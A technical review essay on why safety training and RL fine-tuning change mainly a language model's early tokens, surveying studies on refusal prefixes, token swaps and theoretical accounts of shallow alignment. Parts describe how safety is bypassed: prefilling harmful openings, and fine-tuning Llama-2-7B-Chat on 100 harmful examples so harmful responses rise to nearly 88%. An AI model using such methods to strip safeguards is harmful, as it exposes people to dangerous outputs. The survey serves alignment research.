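| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Two words removed about three quarters of Llama's harmful responses and nine tenths of Gemma's. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by training them to start one.

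The reverse test gave a matching but less complete result. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty. Most of the effect came from the first ten tokens, but the model still avoided harmful content in 43% of cases after forty, so its safety training must have had some effect later in the response.

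Qi and colleagues also measured how safety training is undone by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They recorded the loss, the gradient norm and the KL divergence at each token position, and all three were largest over the first few tokens. The gradient formula predicts this, because the model assigns high probability to a refusal and the training text contains something else. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and those six updates took fewer than four passes through the data.

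Later studies have found a similar pattern in other models, though some of the evidence is weaker. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counted the tokens that a base Llama model favoured more than a safety-trained one did. On harmful requests there were about 45 such tokens at each of the first three positions and about 35 from the sixteenth on, while on harmless requests the counts were 30 and 25. The base model was Llama 3.1 and the safety-trained one Llama 3, so some of the difference between them may come from changes between the two releases.

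*A2D* (2025) measured the shift in diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a response in any order. The KL divergence was high for the tokens filled in earliest and fell quickly after that, whichever order the researchers used. The shift seems to depend more on when a token is filled in than on its position in the response.

The concentration also depends on the method of safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a safety-trained model that assesses a request before deciding whether to answer, and compares it with a counterpart that had no safety training. The divergence between the two was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. Both models differed sharply from the original base model at the first position, though, because both had learned to assess first. A researcher who compared only with the base model might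 have mistaken this change of format for a change in safety. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found that KL divergence stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts.

KL divergence doesn't show whether training made a token more or less likely, as Qi and colleagues point out, so a large value late in a harmful answer could mean that the harmful words became more likely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) avoids this by measuring how far training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered it by 3.3 on average, and a version that introduces the preference data in stages lowered it by 9.0. The study presents the 3.3 figure as the shallow baseline. But if these are natural logarithms, a drop of 3.3 cuts a token's probability to about one twenty-seventh,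 which is a large change so deep into a response. Training can therefore have its greatest effect at the start of a response and still affect later tokens.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

*Sparse but Critical*, published by the Qwen team in March 2026, makes a much more detailed comparison, but it studies reasoning, not safety. The main experiments use the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a GRPO variant that lets a token's probability rise further in each update before clipping stops it and removes the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The trained models wrote 32 solutions to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and the team compared the models' predictions on those solutions.

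On AIME 2024, the JS divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and at more than 98% for SimpleRL. The team calculated these figures using only the most likely tokens in each prediction, up to a total probability of 0.7, because the models also drew their tokens from that set. This truncation hides some changes. If a token's probability rises from 0.75 to 0.99, for example, it is the only one left in both predictions, and the divergence is zero. The team therefore repeated the measurement with estimates of the full predictions and again found that most positions had barely changed. The pattern also held for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and for a set of graduate-level science questions.

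The average shift was largest at the start of a solution, fell through the middle and rose modestly towards the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Within a single solution, however, large shifts were scattered throughout.

Token identity poorly predicted where large shifts would appear. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at positions with a large shift, yet the shift was small at the great majority of its occurrences. The size of the shift depended on the point in the solution where the word appeared.

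Where predictions changed, training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, the first choice stayed the same and only the probabilities changed. Under DAPO, about 5% of first choices had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. The Qwen team notes that these rare changes may still matter, since the stronger model had more of them.

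The team also tracked the shifts throughout a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The largest shifts grew faster than the rest, so the change became more concentrated.

### Uncertain and confident positions

The algorithm partly determines whether the changes fall where the base model was uncertain. SimpleRL's large shifts were mostly at positions where the base model's entropy was high. DAPO's were at both high- and low-entropy positions, so it also overturned some confident predictions. To find the cause, the Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice, changing only the upper clipping limit. With the looser limit, more of the large shifts were at positions where the base model had been confident. The stricter limit produced fewer large shifts, but the largest were larger than those under the looser limit.

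Other studies of mathematics found a strong link between the base model's uncertainty and where training changes its top choice of token. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four pairs of base and trained models on text that the base models wrote. The trained model's most likely token differed from the base model's at about 1 to 4% of positions, and it was nearly always one of the base model's top five. The base model's average entropy at those positions was 7.6 to 12.6 times as high as elsewhere.

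Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used the base model alone to try to predict which tenth of positions had the largest KL divergence. For a random pair of positions, one from that tenth and one from the rest, entropy identified the one from the tenth about 95% of the time, while relative position in the response did little better than chance. But for the tenth of positions where training had most lowered the log-probability of the written token, the best single predictor was right only 63% of the time, on a separate set of problems.

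Part of the link with entropy is arithmetic. Suppose training adds 1 to the logit of the second most likely token. If the top two probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, they become 0.31 and 0.69, and the top token changes. If they were 0.98 and 0.02, they become only 0.95 and 0.05. A training method that moved logits by the same amount everywhere would therefore still appear to target uncertain positions. DAPO's changes at confident positions are more informative because they require much larger logit changes.

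### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Sparse but Critical* also tests a supervised version of Qwen2.5-32B to see whether sparse shifts are typical of all fine-tuning. The Qwen team trained this version for five passes on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It had many more large shifts than the DAPO model. The shifts were again largest near the start of the response, but they stayed large throughout. Supervised training also promoted more tokens to which the base model had given low probability.

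The two training recipes differ in more than the loss. The supervised model learned to imitate another model's reasoning, while the DAPO model learned from its own solutions, which already resembled its predictions. Each trained model was also measured on its own text, and DeepSeek-style reasoning may be less like what the base model would write. Supervised training on text closer to the model's own might well produce sparser changes. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the two assistants with only supervised training had shifted about as few tokens as Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

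### Swapping tokens between the two models

To test whether the shifted positions affect the answer, the Qwen team had the base model write a solution and measured the JS divergence at every step. Whenever it exceeded a threshold, the trained model chose the next token, and then the base model continued. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote the solution and the base model chose the tokens at the high-divergence positions. The thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.1.

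| Problems and trained model | Who writes | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy without swaps (%) | Accuracy with swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.86%) | 8.23 | over 25 |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5%) | 25.52 | under 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.23 | over 44 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |
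| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base model | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3 | over 14 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained model | 31 (4.73%) | 12.71 | under 4 |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base model | 230 (6.47%) | 5 | over 33 |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained model | 181 (9.89%) | 32 | under 4.5 |

With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, about 38 of the trained model's tokens per solution were enough to reproduce the whole gain from training, and putting back about 29 of the base model's tokens was enough to remove it. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive. Swapping tokens at random positions improved accuracy much more slowly. The base model's tokens that were put back were mostly reasonable in context, but they still led to wrong solutions.

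The counts exclude positions where the second model chose the same token that the first would have written. With these included, SimpleRL chose the token at 7.58% of positions on AIME 2024, about twice the 3.86% in the table. DAPO's larger gain took 280 changed tokens per solution, which is a small share of a long text but still many separate choices.

Part of the recovery is built into the method. If the trained model takes over wherever the two predictions differ a lot, the combination is bound to resemble the trained model to some degree. For a version of the rule that uses KL divergence with a threshold $\varepsilon$, *Sparse but Critical* proves that

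$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, P_{\text{trained}}) \le \varepsilon \cdot \mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

Here $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{trained}}$ are the probabilities of whole solutions under the combination and under the trained model, and $N_0$ is the number of positions where tokens still come from the first model. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such positions, the limit is 27, which is far too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. The experiment was therefore needed to test whether accuracy would be similar, and it succeeded because most of these positions were far from the threshold.

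The version by Akgül and colleagues is a weaker test. They used greedy decoding and replaced the base model's token wherever the trained model preferred another one from the base model's top five. Almost no disagreements fell outside the top five, so this procedure produces nearly the same text as the trained model alone. They report that it matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, but this was almost guaranteed. The small number of replacements needed is more informative. In another experiment, they used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, without checking whether the two models disagreed. This again matched the trained model on one of the four pairs, came close on another, and recovered a substantial part of the gain on the remaining two.

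In a swap that gave the base model more freedom, Zhang and colleagues used the trained model's first choice wherever it differed from the base model's, and otherwise let the base model draw a token at random from its own prediction. On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.00% of attempts and the trained model 19.32%. With about 4% of tokens from the trained model, the combination solved 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77.0 to 108.6%). The combination outperformed the trained model when each had 256 attempts per problem, solving 67.5% of the problems compared with 61.4%.

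Zhang and colleagues found that forcing the base model to start its solutions with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its accuracy to 13.23%, which was about 35% of the gain. Using the trained model's choices at later positions where the two models disagreed added another 5.2 points. When the base model's own first choice was used at those positions instead, still starting with "Alright", accuracy reached only 14.74%. So most of the later benefit came from the trained model's particular choices rather than from avoiding random ones.

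These choices would be hard to guess from a list of important words. In successful solutions to problems the base model had always failed, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2%. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points reduced accuracy to 4.48%.

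The number of replacements needed also depends on the measure used to select positions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a companion study from the Qwen team, had the base model propose each token and compared several rules for replacing it. The best rule replaced a token if training had lowered its log-probability by more than a set amount, and it reached the trained model's accuracy with about 10% of tokens replaced. Selecting by KL divergence required more replacements, and selecting by the base model's entropy required even more.

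The refusal example shows why a signed measure would require fewer interventions. Training moved the prediction after "I" from mostly "can" to mostly "can't". A divergence rule intervenes at this position every time, even if the base model has already proposed "can't", while the signed rule intervenes only if the base model has proposed "can" or "'ll". Entropy did worst, which suggests that many uncertain positions had not changed in any way that mattered.

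All of these swap experiments concern mathematics with checkable answers. The nearest equivalent for safety is Qi and colleagues' test with refusal words, where the effect was more concentrated. Opening a response with "I cannot" removed about three quarters of Llama's harmful responses, while "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain in mathematics. A refusal follows almost automatically from its opening, but a mathematical solution can still go wrong at many later points. The effect may also be less concentrated for values and preferences that show up throughout a response, such as a tendency to flatter.

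### From changed outputs back to training

Swaps show which choices matter when a model writes, but not which tokens in the training data the model learned those choices from.

When training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, the Qwen team adjusted each token's advantage by up to 15% according to how much the model's prediction at that position had recently changed. Accuracy, averaged over three sets of problems and three runs, was 42.48% with ordinary DAPO, 45.05% when they favoured the tokens where predictions were changing most, and 44.92% when they favoured those where predictions were changing least. If the learning signal came mainly from the positions where predictions change most, favouring the positions where they change least should have lowered accuracy.

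Sparse changes in the outputs also don't imply sparse changes in the weights. *Sparse but Critical* compares the total size of the weight changes in models trained on equal amounts of data for equal numbers of steps. In Qwen2.5-32B, the weights moved by about 0.3% of their average size under reinforcement learning and 0.7% under supervised training. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were about 0.3% and 1.9%. The Qwen team interprets this as a sign of sparse, targeted adjustments under reinforcement learning. But the total could be the same whether a few weights changed a lot or all of them changed slightly.

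Akgül and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on the trained model's predictions for 100 problems. The adapter had under 0.5% as many parameters as the base model but could reproduce the trained model's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, so the change has a compact description. The change isn't sparse in the weights, because LoRA's product $BA$ generally changes every entry of a matrix.

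## Why safety training changes mostly the first words

Several researchers have tried to explain why safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a response. Young (2026) gives the most complete mathematical argument in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgements of responses supply the score. Young argues that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual training objective, so more data or better optimisation would not deepen it. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

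### How expected harm changes from token to token

Young gives each complete response a harm score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Let $h_t$ be the expected score of the complete response given its first $t$ tokens. Then $h_0$ is the model's average harm score, and after the last token $h_t$ is the response's actual score.

This sequence is a martingale: given the text so far, the average of its next value equals its current value. That follows from the definition, because the current value is already an average over every possible next token. Each token changes the expected harm by an amount called its innovation:

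$$\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

The innovations average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. Young calls the average squared innovation, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$, the harm information at position $t$. The sum of $I_t$ over all positions equals the variance of harm across the model's responses, so $I_t$ measures how much of that variance comes from the token at position $t$.

Safety training tries to lower expected harm by following its gradient. The score function, $\nabla_\theta \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, is the direction in parameter space that makes the token $y_t$ more likely. Young proves that

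$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Bigl[\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The proof starts from a standard result in reinforcement learning, that the gradient of expected harm is the average of harm multiplied by the sum of the tokens' score functions. Young then writes harm as its average plus one innovation per token, which is the change in expected harm when that token is chosen. Innovations before position $t$ are fixed when the model chooses token $t$, and that token's score function averages zero, so the product of the two averages zero. Later innovations average zero whichever token the model chooses, so their products with the score function also average zero. Only the innovation at $t$ is left, so a position receives a signal only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm.

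If the first $k$ tokens completely determine how harmful the response is, $h_t$ stays constant after that, so every later covariance is zero. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. When later tokens still matter slightly, the gradient is small but not zero. Its norm is at most $\sqrt{I_t \bar F}$, where $\bar F$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of the score function.

### A two-token example

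Suppose a model responds to a harmful request in two tokens. With the first, it either complies, with probability 0.3, or refuses. Refusals are always harmless. Responses that comply may all be harmful, or the second token may determine whether they are, in which case half are harmful.

| | Complying always leads to harm | Complying leads to harm half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm at the start | 0.30 | 0.15 |
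| Expected harm after complying | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harm information, token one | 0.21 | 0.0525 |
| Harm information, token two | 0 | 0.075 |
| Gradient size, token one | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| Gradient size, token two | 0 | 0.075 |

In the first case, complying raises expected harm by 0.7 and refusing lowers it by 0.3. The harm information at the first token is therefore 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and the second token has none because the first already determines the harm. In the second case, the first token changes expected harm by half as much, so its harm information is a quarter as large. The second token determines whether the harm is 0 or 1, a variance of 0.25, but the model reaches that choice only 30% of the time, so the second token's harm information is 0.075.

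The table gives gradients for the log-odds of each choice. In the second case, token two has more harm information but a smaller gradient, so harm information limits how large the gradient can be, but positions with more of it don't always have larger gradients.

Harm information predicts the finished model better. Young considers an objective that sums expected harm, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, and the KL divergence from the original model. When $\lambda$ is small, the divergence at each position after training is at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$. In the two-token example, it is almost exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 I_t$. Token two therefore shifts more, despite its smaller gradient. The model rarely reaches that position, so changing its prediction there adds little to the KL penalty.

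### What the argument assumes

The gradient theorem applies to responses that the model writes itself and that training scores for harm. Even for these responses, the signal beyond the horizon is zero only on average. Suppose that complying always leads to harm and that two words are equally likely to come next. Each time the model writes one of them, training lowers that word's probability. These changes cancel over many responses but may not in a small batch, so the later predictions can drift at random.

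Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use a harm score, so how strongly it trains a token depends on how well the model predicted that token, even if the response is already safe. In the refusal "I can't help with that.", 16% of the loss comes from the tokens after "can't", although the model has already refused by then. DPO also trains on fixed responses. With ideal data, it has the same optimal solution as a reward objective with a KL penalty, so Young's result about the finished model might apply to DPO, but the gradient theorem doesn't. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also measured large changes at later tokens, which is consistent with DPO penalizing the later tokens of rejected responses.

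The theorem also requires early tokens to determine how harmful the answer will be, and they rarely do so completely. In Qi and colleagues' test, Llama-2-7B-Chat often avoided harmful content even when given the first forty tokens of a harmful answer. But a model that has learned to refuse seldom writes such openings itself, so it gets little training on how to recover from them. In the second case of the example, reducing the probability of complying from 30% to 1% lowers the gradient from 0.105 to 0.005 at token one and from 0.075 to 0.0025 at token two. This explanation of shallow alignment needs a weaker assumption than Young's, because it holds even when the harm is still undecided after the model complies.

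*ShallowDefend* provides a test where the horizon is known, because its model writes an assessment and an explicit decision before it replies. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the decision is correct and whether a reply follows. Apart from the need to write some reply, the decision determines the reward, so Young's theorem implies that the reply tokens contribute nothing to the average gradient.

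The researchers masked the reply tokens and trained the model again. It became more robust and its answers were as good as before, but it refused harmless requests somewhat more often. This supports the prediction that safety training doesn't need the reply tokens, although the extra refusals suggest that those tokens had some effect, unless they come from chance differences between training runs. In a separate experiment, with a reward based on the reply itself, removing the decision line lowered safety on every test, while removing the assessment did much less damage.

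Young's result about the finished model also depends on the assumptions that training changes the model only slightly and that each position has its own parameters. The first assumption matters little for predictions beyond the horizon. If a model could set every prediction freely, the best solution would multiply each response's original probability by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}}$. Responses with the same first $k$ tokens would have the same harm and the same multiplier, so predictions after those tokens would not change, however large $\lambda$ was.

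The assumption of separate parameters for each position is much less realistic, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. Young's covariance formula still holds with shared parameters, but it no longer determines where predictions change. Young shows that gradients from early positions can then change predictions beyond the horizon.

Young calls such shifts incidental and proves that they are uncorrelated with expected harm. But the proof assumes that the harm is already fixed, and a fixed quantity can't correlate with anything. The proof doesn't apply if a late refusal could still make the response safer. Young also makes a testable prediction that after harmful text, a safety-trained model should be about as likely to start refusing as the original model, even where the two models' predictions differ. *ShallowDefend* may provide some evidence against this, because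 training changed the decisions and also made the replies themselves harder to turn harmful. If that also happens when the reward depends only on the decision, shared parameters are the likely cause.

### The recovery penalty

To get a signal at later positions, Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover from harmful text. The new objective is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\bigl(1 - p(R \mid y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

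$R$ is a set of tokens that suggest the model is turning back towards safety, such as "Sorry", and $Q$ is a collection of harmful texts. The penalty has strength $\mu$, and a discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ can weaken it at later positions. The model doesn't have to write the harmful text itself, so this signal remains even when the model almost always refuses.

This matters because anyone who can insert harmful text into a response may otherwise get the model to continue it.

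Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of a recovery token. If the original model gives such tokens a probability of 1%, a penalty with $\mu = 3$ and no discount raises it to 17% at every position. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the probability at the fortieth token rises only to 1.5%. After a long harmful passage, the original probability might be one in a million, and $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ would have to be about 13.8 to raise it to 50%.

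These figures assume that the penalty and the KL term give each harmful text the same weight. The KL term is an average over the model's own responses, which rarely contain such text. Young notes that changing predictions on that text therefore increases the KL term less, so the penalty has a stronger effect than the simple formula implies.

Young presents the penalty as a theoretical basis for adding training examples in which a refusal follows harmful text, but did not train a model with it. The penalty's main practical weakness is that it rewards particular tokens rather than their meaning. For example, Young's recovery tokens include "I", which could begin "I can't continue" or "I would start by". Young also accepts that stopping partway through an answer may sometimes be worse than finishing it and adding context.

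### Predictable refusals

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) offers an explanation that applies to supervised training and DPO. Models tend to continue a response the way they began it, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. Once a refusal has started, the original model can already predict much of the rest, so training has less to change there.

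Their theorem assumes that, after some position, the original model gives each token in the training response a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. They show that the gradient from each later token is then at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The gradient formula gives a tighter limit at the logits, $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, this tighter limit is 0.014, compared with 0.14 from their method.

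Lyu and colleagues extend the result to many training steps, but only if the parameters move a limited distance in total. In DPO, the assumption may also become less accurate as training lowers the probabilities of the tokens in harmful responses.

The researchers checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off. They consider values of about 0.5 high for ordinary language, because it can express the same idea in many ways. They treat the result as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

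A token predicted with probability 0.5 still has a substantial gradient. If later tokens have an average probability of 0.5, their gradient norms at the logits average between 0.5 and 0.71. In a fifty-token refusal, the norms of the last 45 tokens would then sum to at least 22, while those of the first five could sum to at most about 7. Predictability can therefore explain why an early token has a larger gradient than a late one, but not why the early positions together would dominate the update.

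Safety training may change mostly the first words because refusals often begin the same way. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) analyses the gradients from the first token of each refusal. When every refusal begins with the same word, the target is identical in every example, so the gradients tend to point the same way. The paper measures the variety of the targets by their stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions they spread over. The stable rank is 1 if all the refusals share a first token, and 10 if ten first tokens are equally common.

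For example, if a thousand refusals each push the first token with size 1 in the same direction, the total is 1,000. If the same refusals contain 45,000 later tokens, each with a push of size 0.5 at right angles to all the others, the total is only about 106. Real gradients won't be exactly parallel or perpendicular, but shared openings could let a few positions outweigh many others. The analysis applies most directly to the model's last layer, and the paper presents the link to the model's internal representation of refusal as a conjecture.

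*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares gradients for four kinds of supervised target. A fixed refusal and an arbitrary fixed string both produced large gradients, and their directions partly agreed. A fixed refusal with an explanation produced a gradient of intermediate size. Natural responses written for each prompt produced much smaller gradients, in a direction nearly at right angles to that of the fixed refusal. An arbitrary string doesn't make a response meaningfully safer, so a large gradient in supervised training doesn't show that a token determines whether a response is harmful. The targets also differed in length and relevance to the prompt, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of predictability.

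### The chance of reaching a position

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how small changes in a model's predictions affect its alignment score $S$, the probability that it gives an aligned response:

$$\Delta S \approx \sum_t \sum_{y_{<t}} p(y_{<t}) \sum_v q(v \mid y_{<t})\,\Delta p(v \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $q(v \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that the response will turn out aligned if $v$ comes next. The factor $p(y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model writes the preceding text, so it weights a changed prediction by how often the model reaches that point. Huang and colleagues connect this weighting with shallow alignment, because short openings are usually more probable than long ones.

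However, there are many more possible long openings than short ones, and the probabilities of all openings of the same length add up to 1. In the two-token example, the first choice has a weight of 1, while the second has a weight of 0.3 after complying and 0.7 after refusing. The gate makes each long opening less important, but it doesn't make late positions less important overall. Huang and colleagues also give a form of the result that replaces the gate with an average over responses that the model writes.

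A second version of their formula explains more. It describes the effect of changing a position's logits as

$$\pi^+\pi^-\,(\tilde p^+ - \tilde p^-)$$

where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities that the response will end up aligned or not, given the text so far, and $\tilde p^+$ and $\tilde p^-$ are the predictions for the next token in each of those cases. The effect disappears when the outcome is certain, or when the next token is equally likely to appear in both kinds of response.

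Apart from its sign, this is Young's covariance in terms of logits. In the second case of the two-token example, $\pi^+\pi^-$ is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 at the start. Complying has a probability of 0.18 among aligned responses and 1 among the others. Multiplying the difference, 0.82, by 0.1275 gives 0.105, the same gradient size as before.

Huang and colleagues go further than Young by distinguishing the positions that supply the training signal from the positions where behaviour changes. In their formula for supervised training, every training token can affect every prediction, by an amount that depends on how similarly the model processes the two. The formula assumes that updates are small and that similarities between tokens stay fairly stable.

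In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed template to responses in many styles. The models trained on the more uniform sets were less safe to begin with and lost their safety faster in later training. This fits the predicted effect of narrow training data, but none of the experiments compared token positions, so they don't test whether early tokens taught the models to refuse.

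### Gradient decay and base-favoured tokens

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way language models generate text in sequence. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they depend on less context, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through more complex attention calculations. They also point out that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters that process them receive gradients from many terms in the loss.

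The first argument is doubtful for a transformer, because the prediction at position 100 passes through the same number of layers as the prediction at position 1, and attention connects distant tokens directly. The second argument is correct about how gradients travel, but it doesn't imply that training changes early predictions more. Gradients from the loss at a late token can flow back through the processing of an early token to improve the late prediction. Bach and colleagues define a gradient size for each position but do not report measurements of it.

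They instead count the tokens to which the original model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained one does. They call these "base-favoured tokens" and treat them as signs of incomplete learning. But any change in a prediction must lower the probability of some tokens and raise that of others, so base-favoured tokens also appear where training has worked as intended. For instance, if training moves probability from "can" to "can't", "can" becomes base-favoured.

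Bach and colleagues attribute the high counts at the start of responses to competition during training, and the base-favoured tokens that remain later to weak gradients. The count can't distinguish between these explanations. The most frequent base-favoured tokens were the end-of-text token, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks, which suggests that many of the differences were in formatting.

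They also penalised base-favoured tokens while the model was generating text. The KL divergence from the original model fell from about 1.8 at the start to 0.5 by around the twentieth token without the penalty, and from about 10 to 6 with it. A penalty can therefore keep the two models' predictions different throughout a response, but it would do so whatever had caused the shallow alignment, because it directly pushes the model away from the original.

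### Where the predictions differ

Young's explanation and that of Lyu and colleagues overlap when a later token is easy to predict, since a nearly certain choice can neither change expected harm much on average nor leave much for supervised training to correct. They differ when the wording is uncertain:

| Later token in the response | Training on the model's own responses to reduce harm | Supervised training on a fixed response |
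|---|---|---|
| Harm settled, wording predictable | No average signal | Small signal |
| Harm settled, wording uncertain | No average signal | Large signal |
| Harm undecided, wording predictable | Small signal | Small signal |
| Harm undecided, wording uncertain | Depends on how much the choice affects harm | Large signal |

Suppose a refusal continues "because reading someone's mail without permission is illegal". The response is already safe, but the reason is hard to predict. Under Young's theorem, these words get no signal on average in reinforcement learning, while supervised training would still teach them. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, that supervised signal can also affect how new responses begin. By Bach and colleagues' argument, the signal should be weak in both kinds of training, simply because the words come late.

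*SAVeR²* found large shifts at late token positions in models trained to reason about safety, which a general decay across positions doesn't easily explain. These shifts are consistent with Young's theorem if the reasoning leaves the outcome undecided for longer. They could also come from a new style of reasoning that the original model predicts poorly, and the KL measurement doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

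Diffusion language models need not write from left to right, so they help separate a token's position from when the model chooses it. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that the tokens these models fill in first influence safety most, and that the influence declines over later steps. This fits Young's account, since harm information depends on the order in which the model chooses tokens. It also fits autoregressive consistency if the tokens already in place make the rest easier to predict. Position may still have its own effect, because the tokens at the beginning of the response also influenced safety substantially.

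## Training on a fraction of the tokens a model generates

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) offers the most direct tests of whether training on a few tokens is enough. Researchers mask most of each answer during training, then test how well the model solves new problems.

RLVR usually gives every token in a response the same advantage, regardless of which part of the response made the answer correct. In GRPO, the advantage is the response's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions to a problem are correct, every token in those two has an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the other six has −0.58. Masking removes some tokens from the update, but the checker still scores the whole answer, so the remaining tokens keep the same advantage.

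### The most uncertain fifth

Wang and colleagues found that only a fifth of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's mathematical solutions had an entropy above 0.672. They call these uncertain positions "forking tokens". Among common tokens, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which connect steps or introduce assumptions. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

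One experiment tested whether high-entropy positions matter by varying the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 spreads out the prediction, and one below 1 concentrates it. Lowering the temperature only at positions with entropy above 0.672 reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others. Raising it moderately at the high-entropy positions improved accuracy, while raising it at the low-entropy ones could make the model write nonsense.

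Some of this follows from how temperature changes probabilities. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, halving the temperature gives 0.9999 and 0.0001, which hardly affects what the model writes. Doubling it raises the less likely candidate to 0.09, which is usually harmful. The test therefore shows where the model has a real choice, but it doesn't show which of those choices determine the answer.

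Training left mostly the same positions uncertain. After DAPO training, 87% of the positions in Qwen3-14B's most uncertain fifth were also in the base model's most uncertain fifth. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured how much reinforcement learning changed predictions at 2,048 positions in mathematical text and found that 70.3% of the total change occurred in the most uncertain tenth of positions. But uncertain predictions are easier to shift, so this doesn't establish where the training signal came from.

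Removing tokens from the loss is a more informative test. Wang and colleagues trained three base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, using either all tokens or only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. They still divided the loss by the total number of tokens, so the mask didn't give the remaining ones extra weight.

| Base model | Tokens used in training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) | Average length (tokens) |
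|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.83 | 45.63 | 66.59 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | Top 20% | 63.54 | 56.67 | 70.69 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.21 | 38.13 | 61.40 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | Top 20% | 50.42 | 42.92 | 64.39 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.33 | 25.42 | 53.71 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top 20% | 34.58 | 26.25 | 54.23 | 5,508 |

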